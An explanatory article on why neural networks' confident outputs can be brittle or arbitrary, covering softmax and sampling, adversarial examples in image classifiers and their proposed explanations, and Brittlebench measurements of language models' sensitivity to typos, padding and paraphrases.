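# Brittle reasoning in deep neural networks: why outputs that look authoritative can be arbitrary

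## What does it mean to call a network's reasoning brittle and its answer arbitrary?

Deep neural networks are the programs behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They often do very well, and the chatbots answer in fluent, assured prose. But the answer sometimes changes when someone mistypes a word in the question, replaces one name with another, or asks again, even though none of these should matter. Critics conclude that the networks do not reason, or do not reason dependably. Defenders point out that the same kind of network now proves theorems. Judging between them requires knowing roughly what a network computes, because its answer can change for several quite different reasons.

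### From scores to sentences

A neural network consists of small computing units arranged in layers, and a deep network has many layers between input and output. Each unit takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its own weights and outputs a single number (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). The weights are set by a training program, which feeds the network an example, such as an image of a handwritten 7 labeled "7", measures how far the output is from the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network maps inputs to outputs quite accurately, but nobody has written down a rule for the mapping, and it is hard to find one by inspecting the weights.

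A network that sorts inputs into categories, a classifier, ends with one score for each category. Scores can be any numbers, including negative ones, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If the scores are u₁ to uₙ, the probability of category i is

exp(uᵢ) / [exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + … + exp(uₙ)]

where exp(u) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power u. The results are all positive and add up to 1. They add up to 1 whatever the input, so a picture that belongs in none of the categories still gets a full set of probabilities, and one of them may be close to 100 percent. A "probability" in this sense is a rescaled score. Whether it matches how often the network is right is a separate matter.

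A language model is a classifier whose categories are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. If the program always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same probabilities yield the same text every time, but the text tends to be generic and repetitive. Most systems therefore sample, picking each token at random according to its probability, so "all" comes up 44 percent of the time and "that" 8 percent. The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until it gets a token that marks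 the end.

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The program divides every score by the temperature before it applies softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59. At 0.1 it reaches 0.95, so the program almost always picks the highest-scoring word. At 10, the four words become almost equally likely. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a single unlikely choice early on can change the rest of the answer.

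In 2022 researchers found that language models did better on simple logic and arithmetic if the prompt contained worked examples, or just an instruction to think step by step. The text a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. Developers train reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, to write a long chain of thought without being asked to. Much of that training uses problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and rewards the model for correct answers. That reward does not by itself require the chain of thought to describe accurately how the model reached its answer.

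### Three ways for an answer to go bad

Suppose a bank lends only when the monthly repayment is at most a third of monthly income. An applicant earns 3,000 euros a month and the repayment would be 900, so the correct decision is to approve. A tester gives a language model the original case and three versions with changes that don't affect the correct decision: one with a typing error, one with the applicant's name changed from Anna to Maria, and one with the two figures in reverse order.

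One model refuses the loan all four times because it applies a limit of a quarter that the bank dropped last year. Its answer is wrong but stable, and it depends on the facts that should decide the matter, income and repayment. Another model approves the loan all four times, but it would approve anyone with this applicant's postcode, whatever they earned. Its answer is right and stable, but the reason for it is bad. The four questions cannot reveal this because none of them changes the postcode. The tester would have to change the postcode, or cut the income to 1,000 euros, and see whether the model still approves the loan.

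Instability is harder to illustrate on its own. Where only one answer is correct, a model that sometimes approves and sometimes refuses must be wrong some of the time, although any one of its answers may be right. But suppose the bank changes its policy and leaves every loan that costs more than a quarter of income to the loan officer's judgment. A model might then approve twice, on the grounds of the applicant's savings, and refuse twice, on the grounds of a recent job change. Both decisions rest on relevant facts and an officer could defend either, but a typing error or a first name determined which one the applicant got.

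A model is brittle if it performs well on some inputs but fails after changes that should not matter. An answer is arbitrary if something irrelevant to the question decided it, as the postcode decided the approval. An arbitrary answer can still be correct. Brittleness shows only across several inputs, whereas a single answer can be arbitrary. The model with the outdated limit is merely mistaken. To tell these faults apart, researchers use perturbations, which are deliberate changes to an input made to see whether the output changes. A meaning-preserving change is a perturbation that leaves the correct answer the same and removes nothing needed to find it. An answer flip occurs when the model's final answer changes after a meaning-preserving change.

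*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), likewise distinguishes outright failure from performance that looks adequate but is unstable. Progress can replace the first problem with the second. GPT-3 largely failed questions about what another person believes. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini can solve many of the standard tests, but according to the survey, simple changes to the tests still disrupt their performance. All three models are now old, but the pattern still matters because a rising test score is compatible with either sound reasoning or brittleness that is harder to detect.

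Engineers call a component brittle if it works very well within certain bounds and breaks readily outside them. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) doubted that deep networks meet this stricter definition. The best image classifiers of the time ranked the right label first for fewer than nine in ten images on ImageNet, the standard test, even though the test images were of the same kind as the training images. A system that processed ten images a second would need 99.999997 percent accuracy to reach even the lowest safety level in aviation. Outside their bounds, the networks got worse only gradually, at a rate sometimes comparable to that of humans. Lohn's objection is fair, but it concerns average accuracy, which can decline gradually while many individual answers change.

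### Five claims in one

The broad complaint that a network's confident answers are arbitrary runs together at least five claims, each of which an experiment could refute without touching the others:

1. A model's answers depend on features of the input that have no bearing on the question.
2. The answers vary between runs, when the same model gets the same input again.
3. The answers vary between equally good models.
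4. The reasoning that a model writes out does not determine its answer.
5. The confidence that a model states does not track whether it is right.

Random variation between runs is easily mistaken for dependence on irrelevant features. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) tested language models on arguments that shared one logical structure but used different names and statements. The models got some versions right and others wrong. This looks like dependence on irrelevant features, and the paper treats it as a sign of brittleness. But it also notes that a model may fail a prompt once and solve the identical prompt the next time, which the experiment did not control for. Separating the two explanations requires running each version repeatedly and checking whether new names change the answers more than repetition alone does.

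Neither test detects variation between models. A bank could train two networks on the same records, from different random starting weights, and find that they are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular applicants. Each network might give the same decision every time, even when the bank reworded the question. Whether one of those applicants got the loan would then depend on which network the bank happened to install, and nobody who examined only that network would notice.

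The model that decides by postcode could well write out a faultless calculation using 3,000 and 900. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that such written reasoning can mislead, and that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. A chain of thought might still make a model's answers more stable without explaining them. *Brittlebench* (2026) examines whether writing out the reasoning makes models less brittle, and whether the benefit depends on the perturbation leaving the reasoning intact.

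A model's stated confidence is the part of the complaint that most concerns ordinary users, who usually see one answer and have nothing to compare it with. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), a study using short questions about how many brothers and sisters a girl called Alice has, found that models often expressed strong confidence in wrong answers and gave persuasive explanations for them. An unstable model would do much less damage if it reported 55 percent confidence.

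### Missing abstraction, noise or bad tests?

Researchers have long disagreed about what brittleness implies about a network's reasoning. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised doubts about an earlier kind of neural network in 1988. The best-known sceptic of the deep-learning period is the psychologist Gary Marcus, whose *Deep Learning* (2018) set out ten concerns about the technique, including that the patterns it extracts "are more superficial than they initially appear". As evidence, it cited A3C, a game-playing system from DeepMind, which failed at the brick-breaking game Breakout when researchers changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. It also cited a test of sixteen networks that answered questions about a passage of text, in which average accuracy fell from 75 to 36 percent when researchers added a distracting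 sentence.

Marcus attributes such failures to a lack of abstraction. People can grasp a rule that contains a variable ("whatever goes in, comes out") and apply it to unfamiliar kinds of cases. He argues that networks fill in the gaps between their training examples but cannot go beyond them. In 1997 Marcus trained small three-layer networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks could then copy some new even numbers, but they failed on every odd number, returning 14 for 15, for instance. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so none of the training examples had a 1 in that position.

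The experiment is very clear, but the networks were tiny, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how far its lesson carries over to models many orders of magnitude larger. Marcus also never dismissed deep learning entirely. In Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, he calls it "a terrific tool for some kinds of problems", mainly perceptual ones, but no panacea.

Other researchers attribute similar failures to noise or to a badly designed test. In 2025, a team at Apple reported that reasoning models collapse on puzzles beyond a certain complexity. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) accepted the observation but argued that features of the experiment confounded the conclusion. These explanations lead to different predictions. If a failure is noise, taking the majority answer over many attempts should reduce it. If it comes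 from the test, fixing the test should remove it. But if the model lacks the abstraction, the failure should persist after both remedies and return whenever a problem differs enough from the training data.

The two camps still largely disagreed in the summer of 2026. Quanta Magazine's July essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks reasoning models work better than their predecessors, but that the text they generate does not necessarily reflect what happens inside them, and that much of it can be removed without harm. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University has a working hypothesis that the models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, something between pattern matching and reasoning, and that the chain of thought helps that retrieval. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's model reasons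 "like a human would", and attributes the Apple result to a training quirk in obsolete models that is absent from GPT-5.5 and its successors. Bubeck speaks for a company that sells the models, and his claim comes from an interview, not an experiment. But every researcher in the essay, including the sceptics, acknowledged that failures found in small, open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones.

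On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to some 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded with a post ironically titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), using a dismissive name for language models that dates from 2021. Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but also stressed the months of expert human guidance behind it and denied that it meant artificial general intelligence had arrived (*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus,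 2026). Marcus had been more pointed about an earlier batch of results from OpenAI. *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) argued that because the company had not disclosed how often its system failed, outsiders could not tell a step toward general intelligence from a clever use of Lean in a field where software can check every answer.

Models now solve problems that defeated mathematicians for generations, yet they still fail at elementary tasks. This is more puzzling than the situation in 2018, when sceptics could point to failures on easy tasks without having to account for famous theorems. People in the field call the pattern "jagged intelligence", but the term doesn't explain it. Tal Linzen, who works at New York University and Google, would be satisfied with a system that can apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning.

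## What did tiny changes to images reveal about neural networks?

Researchers first found extreme brittleness in image classifiers. An image is a grid of numbers, so a tester can change it by an exactly known amount while a person still sees the same thing. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network labeled correctly, picked a wrong label for each, and used an optimization program to search for the smallest change that would make the network give that label. The search succeeded for every image and network they tried. One network was AlexNet, the classifier that had set off the deep learning boom the year before. It labeled a whole series of altered photographs "ostrich", although people could hardly tell them from the originals. The researchers gave the name "adversarial examples" to inputs that a search has altered slightly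 so that a model gets them wrong.

Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes. In tests on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a typical size of 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, yet about half of them still got the right label.

The weakness extended beyond a single training run. Adversarial examples made for one small digit-recognition network fooled another, with layers half as wide, 20 percent of the time, while somewhat stronger random noise never fooled it. Some examples also fooled networks trained on entirely different images.

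### Many small pushes in one direction

The original search took a lot of computation. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described a much faster method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image and L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For each pixel, the gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. The method uses only the sign of each rate, brightening or darkening every pixel by the same small amount ε, whichever increases the loss. It doesn't change the network's weights, which are what training adjusts.

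A single step of this kind made a maxout network, a design of the time, mislabel 89 percent of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 98 percent in the wrong answers. The step was quite large, a quarter of the pixel range, but people can still read the altered digits easily. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, changed its label for a photograph after a step of about the smallest brightness difference that an ordinary image file can store.

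Simple arithmetic explains how such small steps can have such a large effect. Suppose a classifier with a single layer has to tell dogs from cats in gray pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. It has 10,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, and the total is the log-odds of "dog": the logarithm of the probability of a dog divided by the probability of a cat. The weights have an average size of 0.05, some positive and some negative. Now raise every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lower every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each of these changes pushes the total up, by 0.0005 on average, and together they shift it by

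0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5

If the log-odds of "dog" were −2.5, they are now 2.5, and the probability has gone from 8 percent to 92 percent, although no pixel has changed by more than a hundredth of its range. In general, the shift is ε·m·n, where ε is the largest change to any one pixel, m is the average size of the weights, and n is the number of inputs. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs even though ε stays the same.

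The same arithmetic explains why random noise has so little effect. If a coin toss decided whether each pixel went up or down by 0.01, most of the changes would cancel out. With weights all of size 0.05, the total would typically shift by 0.0005 × √10,000, or 0.05. This is a hundredth of the earlier shift, so the probability of "dog" would still be about 8 percent.

### Confident labels for meaningless pictures

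An adversarial example is a recognizable image that the network mislabels. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) instead looked for images that show nothing recognizable but still get a confident label. Their program altered images at random and kept any image that scored higher for some category than the previous best. With LeNet, a digit classifier, fewer than 50 rounds of this produced images like television static that the network labeled as particular digits with 99.99 percent confidence.

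AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across its 1,000 categories was only about 22 percent, though for 45 of them the program found an image that AlexNet classified with more than 99 percent confidence. A second version of the program, which tended to produce regular patterns, reached a median of 88 percent after 5,000 rounds.

These patterns shared features with the objects AlexNet mistook them for. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Many images contained repeated copies of one element, and removing some of the copies often made AlexNet slightly less confident. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that such networks tend to learn local details rather than the overall structure of objects. Red stitching is good evidence of a baseball, but AlexNet had no check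 for whether the image showed a ball.

Softmax partly explains these confident labels for nonsense, since its probabilities always add up to 100 percent, but it does not force the network to give nearly everything to one category. Goodfellow and colleagues got confident labels without searching for images that would produce them. They fed pure random noise to a maxout network trained on digits, and in 98 percent of cases it gave more than half of the probability to a single digit. Nguyen and colleagues added a category for fooling images to their digit classifier and retrained it, but a new search still found images that fooled it, even after many rounds of this process.

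### Training against the worst case

The obvious remedy for adversarial examples is to include them in the training data with their correct labels. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this, the maxout network's error rate on attacked digits fell from 89 to 18 percent, although it was still very confident in the errors that remained. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) turned the idea into a precise goal, which they wrote as a min-max problem:

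min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for a change to the image. S is the set of allowed changes, such as those that change no pixel by more than ε. The inner part is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause, and the outer part chooses the weights that make this loss as low as possible. In practice, the training program takes several small gradient-sign steps from each image and pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images and repeats the process with the next batch.

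If the program could solve the inner problem exactly, a low enough loss on an image would guarantee that no change in S could fool the network there, though changes outside S still might. The program can only approximate the solution, so Mądry and colleagues tested how much it might be missing by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. This is good evidence, though not proof, that gradient-based searches are not missing much worse changes in S.

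Adversarial training helps a great deal within that limit. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the network ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The conventionally trained version labeled 94.1 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, but only 0.7 percent after an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. The adversarially trained version labeled 87.8 percent correctly without the attack and 61.6 percent with it.

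ImageNet is harder. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for four strong robust classifiers. The best, Swin-L, correctly labels 79.7 percent of unaltered images, but only 62.3 percent when a standard set of attacks can change each pixel by up to 4/255. ResNet-101 drops from 71.0 to 42.2 percent. More than a decade after the discovery, attackers can still make robust ImageNet classifiers mislabel a sizable share of the images they would otherwise get right.

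Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel (2026) measured this loss in *VanillaBench*, which compares 186 adversarially trained networks with conventionally trained ones. The 30 adversarially trained ImageNet networks average 73.1 percent on unaltered images, 17.9 points below the best conventional classifier, partly because that classifier has a better architecture. Compared with conventional networks of the same architecture, they average 8.5 points lower, ranging from 20.5 points lower to 0.4 higher. Even this may understate the loss, because Bunzel took the conventional accuracies from the original training recipes, and newer recipes have improved on them.

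### What do the errors depend on?

Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist, and the explanation affects whether the errors count as arbitrary. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed near-linearity. Most modern networks consist largely of parts whose output changes in a straight line with their input, because such parts are easier to train. A deep network might therefore behave much like the one-layer classifier of dogs and cats. As evidence, when a deep maxout network and a one-layer classifier both mislabeled an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong digit 85 percent of the time. On this account, the errors are arbitrary because they result from many brightness changes unrelated to which digit is on the page, but they are also predictable because networks trained for the same task learn similar weights.

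Later measurements count against a strict version of this explanation. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions, and within each region the output is an exactly linear function of the input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Small effects can add up across several regions, so accumulation may still be part of the cause.

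In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced the problem to the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as how furry it looks. With two categories, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to go with the right label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker chooses the change δ that makes y·f(x + δ) as small as possible. Some features might be useful but not robust, so that they predict the label well but an attacker can reverse them with a change that nobody can see.

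To find out whether such features exist, the team altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a conventional network gave it a wrong label, then relabeled the image to match. A picture of a dog with invisible changes toward "cat" was now labeled "cat". To a person, the whole collection looked mislabeled. The researchers trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled pictures. When they had picked the wrong labels at random, the new network got 63.3 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing. They also tried a fixed scheme in which, for example, every dog became a cat. This made the visible content consistently misleading, but the network still got 43.7 percent right.

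The invisible changes must therefore contain information that helps to recognize real cats. This would also explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, since it stops a network from using patterns that predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon, because people decide which changes ought to make no difference.

Whether that makes the answers arbitrary depends on the question. The postcode in the loan example might predict repayment quite well and still have no place in the bank's rule. Similarly, an invisible pattern is evidence of which label such a picture usually has, but it becomes irrelevant to which animal is in the picture once somebody has altered the pattern without changing the animal. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the further question of whether people would also use these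 features to sort things if they could recognize them.

Some adversarial examples do not exploit useful features. Crawford and colleagues trained five copies of ResNet-50 in the same way from different random starting weights, attacked one, and checked whether the altered pictures also affected the combined output of the other four. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255, 64 percent of the successful examples shifted that combined output by less than a tenth of the usual distance between the two categories. At a limit of 8/255, only 0.2 percent did.

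An error that only one copy makes depends on the random numbers that copy started from, so it is arbitrary under any interpretation. Such errors also tend to be fragile. When the researchers built examples to fool just one copy, the small rotations, crops, flips and color shifts used in training restored the right label 86 percent of the time. When they repeated the relabeling experiment with such examples, the new network did about as well as guessing.

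A more recent explanation concerns how networks store features. On this view, a feature such as fur or a wheel corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. The last layer of ResNet-18 before its category scores has 512 outputs, so it has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, yet ImageNet alone has 1,000 categories. More features fit if their directions overlap a little, an arrangement called superposition. The drawback is interference, because activating one feature slightly activates the others that overlap with it. The strength that the network reads for feature j is

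aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ·(vᵢ·vⱼ)

where aᵢ is the true strength of feature i and vᵢ·vⱼ is the overlap between the two directions. An ordinary image contains few features at a time, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many at once. If 200 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for "dog", as much as a dog feature at full strength.

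Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using toy networks that had to represent 100 features with only 20 units. Making the features rarer led the networks to pack in more of them, which generally made the networks more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced the packing. The researchers could not control superposition directly in ResNet-18, a real network, so they trained a second network to break a layer's outputs down into features. It did this more accurately for robust versions of ResNet-18, which they took as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, and Arora et al. (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that nobody has tested for other factors that could affect the measure.

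The best evidence so far comes from *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, by Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026). They built small networks for which they could calculate in advance, from the overlaps between features, the most damaging change to an input. The changes found by an ordinary attack closely matched the calculated ones, scoring 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score 0. Correlations in the training data determined how the features were arranged. As these correlations pushed separately trained networks toward the same arrangement, the share of attacks on one network that also worked on another rose from 5 to 98 percent. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not the only possible cause. They also found the predicted patterns in vision transformers trained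 to classify images, though they had modified most of these to force features to overlap.

If interference is responsible, the errors are arbitrary in a strong sense, because features unrelated to dogs produce the answer "dog" merely by overlapping with the network's representation of dogs. The errors are still not random, since the overlaps determine them. This explanation and the one based on useful features could both be right. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes a network drop the features that an attacker can easily reverse, which leaves fewer features to pack together. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabeling experiment worked because the invisible changes were interfering combinations of features that really are useful. The experiment therefore cannot settle which explanation is right, but it does show that not all adversarial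 examples are accidents of a particular network.

### Images that divide robust classifiers

A network that resists small changes to a photograph can still separate two categories in a place where no person would. Reznik and colleagues looked for such cases by comparing four robust classifiers (ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L) in pairs. For each pair, a search program adjusted the input to BigGAN, an image generator, until one classifier gave a high probability to one category, such as lion, and the other gave a high probability to a different category, such as race car. This produced 1,008 images, three for each combination of 6 pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of categories. Sixty participants each judged 168 images by choosing between the two classifiers' labels, so ten people judged each image.

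People mostly agreed with one another. The majority choice of nine participants matched the tenth person's answer 85 to 87 percent of the time. On images built against a given classifier, that classifier matched people's choices only 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. It matched them no more often on images where all ten people agreed.

These numbers partly follow from the experiment's design. The two classifiers in a pair always preferred opposite labels, so each person's choice matched exactly one of them, and their average had to be 50 percent. But the design didn't force all four classifiers to score near that average, as they did. In the researchers' simulations, a classifier that drew its boundaries where people do scored 86 to 88 percent, far above any of the four.

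Each of the four classifiers agreed with people more often on images made with the other three, matching their choices 64.6 to 72.0 percent of the time. Another 17 robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. Much of the near-chance result is therefore specific to the classifier under attack, but a smaller gap remains between the classifiers as a group and people. Among the 17, those that resisted attacks better did not agree noticeably more with people.

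This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because adversarial training controls a network's output only in a small neighborhood around each training image, and the generated images could lie far outside those neighborhoods. People may also have odd blind spots, but the experiment could not reveal them, because searching for one person's blind spots would require far more answers than anyone could give.

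### From pixels to words

This research has two lessons for language models. The first is that worst-case and average-case tests can't replace each other. A worst-case test searches for any allowed change that causes an error, while an average-case test tries a sample of changes and counts the errors. The one-layer classifier of dogs and cats would do very well on an average-case test with random noise and very badly on a worst-case test with changes of the same size. Someone who makes occasional typing errors needs the average-case result, while anyone who faces an opponent or must rule out failure altogether needs the worst-case one.

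In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models on changes that were not tailored to each model, such as blur, colored masks over the image and artistic renderings. After these changes, conventional supervised models failed on an average of 34 percent of the images they had previously labeled correctly, while the best model, DINOv2-G, failed on 10 percent. A tenfold increase in model size went with a drop of about 13 points in the failure rate, but the larger models had often been trained on more data as well, so size may not explain the whole drop.

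The other lesson is that a limit on how much each pixel can change is only a rough guide to whether a picture still shows the same thing. Image researchers usually assume that it does, but some changes within the limit alter what a small picture shows. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) predicted that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would level off at about 90 percent however large the networks became. They estimated from a small test that people's accuracy would level off there too, because some of the attacked pictures no longer matched their labels. Conversely, a change can go far beyond any pixel limit and leave the meaning intact. When Zimmerli and colleagues covered pictures with heavy geometric masks, six participants still named the objects correctly more than 93 percent of the time.

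Text lacks even a rough substitute of this kind. A word cannot be shifted by a hundredth of its range as a pixel can, so thousands of invisible changes cannot add up in a sentence as they do in a photograph. The smallest possible edit, a single character, may reverse the meaning, as when "the loan is now due" becomes "the loan is not due", while rewriting the whole sentence may change nothing that matters. A tester who rewords a question must therefore check each time that the correct answer is still the same.

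## Does rewording a question change the answer?

Researchers noticed early on that a language model's test score depends on how the questions are laid out. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied only the capitalization, the spacing and the marks that separate a question from its answer. On one task, this changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by as much as 76 percentage points. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) still cites this figure, but it was an extreme case, and LLaMA-2-13B is long obsolete.

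Researchers at Meta built *Brittlebench* to test whether newer and larger models still have the problem. They published it in March 2026 and revised it in October.

### From typing errors to paraphrases

The Meta program takes questions from existing tests and alters them in four ways. It adds typing errors by misspelling, splitting or merging words, deleting small ones such as "of", or inserting extra spaces. It pads the prompt with five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end. It adds text, such as a persona for the model to adopt or an emotional appeal. It also has GPT-4o paraphrase the question with different words, with a different sentence structure, or without restrictions. Each word has a 50 percent chance of getting a typing error, so the errors are much more frequent than most people's.

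The researchers checked that these changes preserved meaning, most closely for the four riskiest: typing errors, deleted small words, merged words, and split words. For each combination of test and change, three experts labeled 35 examples and GPT-5 labeled 100. GPT-5 judged that only five of its 2,400 examples had lost something crucial, and it agreed with the experts 94 percent of the time. The failures came from damage to critical words. For instance, splitting "greater than" can break a comparison, and deleting "of" or "to" can make the relation between two quantities ambiguous.

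The team tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families on six multiple-choice tests, ranging from school science to graduate-level questions. The table shows the results for five of the eight models. The first column of figures is average accuracy on the original questions, in percent. Each of the other columns shows the largest drop, in percentage points, that any single change of that kind caused.

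| Model | Original questions | Corrupted words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

*Brittlebench* reports a drop of "up to 21 percent" in its summary. That figure comes from Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, which lost 21.6 points, half of its score, when the prompt was put in quotation marks. No other model lost more than 16.5 points from any single change in this comparison.

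Typing errors lowered every model's score, by 4.3 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.3 for GPT-5, and between 7.1 and 9.3 for the open models. Paraphrases replace far more of the text, but only GPT-5 lost more than 1.2 points, and two Llama models scored slightly higher. The researchers offer two explanations. Models may cope better with free rewording than with typing errors, or GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have turned the questions into the kind of standard prose that models handle most easily. The experiment cannot distinguish between these, and people's own rewordings might lower scores more than GPT-4o's did.

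A single change also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases. Models with nearly equal scores can swap places after a very small shift, so this figure alone does not imply large effects. Padding the prompt with line breaks changed the rankings much more than putting spaces around punctuation. The correlation between the rankings before and after was 0.63 for line breaks and 0.91 for spaces, where 1 means the same order.

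The sharpest drops were on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, where corrupted words reduced Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37.2 to 0.9 percent and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.6 to 1.8 percent. The models copied the corrupted words into their programs, writing "numbe r" where the code needed "number", so the programs failed even when the logic was right.

### How much of the variation comes from the wording?

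A model can get a question wrong because the question is hard for it, or because of the way somebody phrased it. The Meta team separates the two with a standard result from statistics, the law of total variance. Let Y be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let D stand for the question, and let P stand for the wording. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term, the variation due to difficulty, is how much the model's average accuracy across all wordings differs from question to question. The second term is how much the results for a single question vary between wordings, averaged over all questions. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the sum of the two terms.

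Suppose a model answers four questions in four wordings each:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Question C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Question D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Half of the 16 answers are right, so the mean is 0.5. Every entry differs from the mean by 0.5, so the total variance is 0.5², or 0.25. The shares in the last column differ from the mean by 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The average of their squares is 0.125, which is the variance due to difficulty. The variance is 0 within questions A and B and 0.25 within C and D, so the average variance due to wording is also 0.125. The brittleness score is 0.125 / 0.25, or 50 percent.

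In this example, the wording determines whether the model answers correctly for half of the questions. Average scores don't show this effect, because the model scores exactly 50 percent under every wording.

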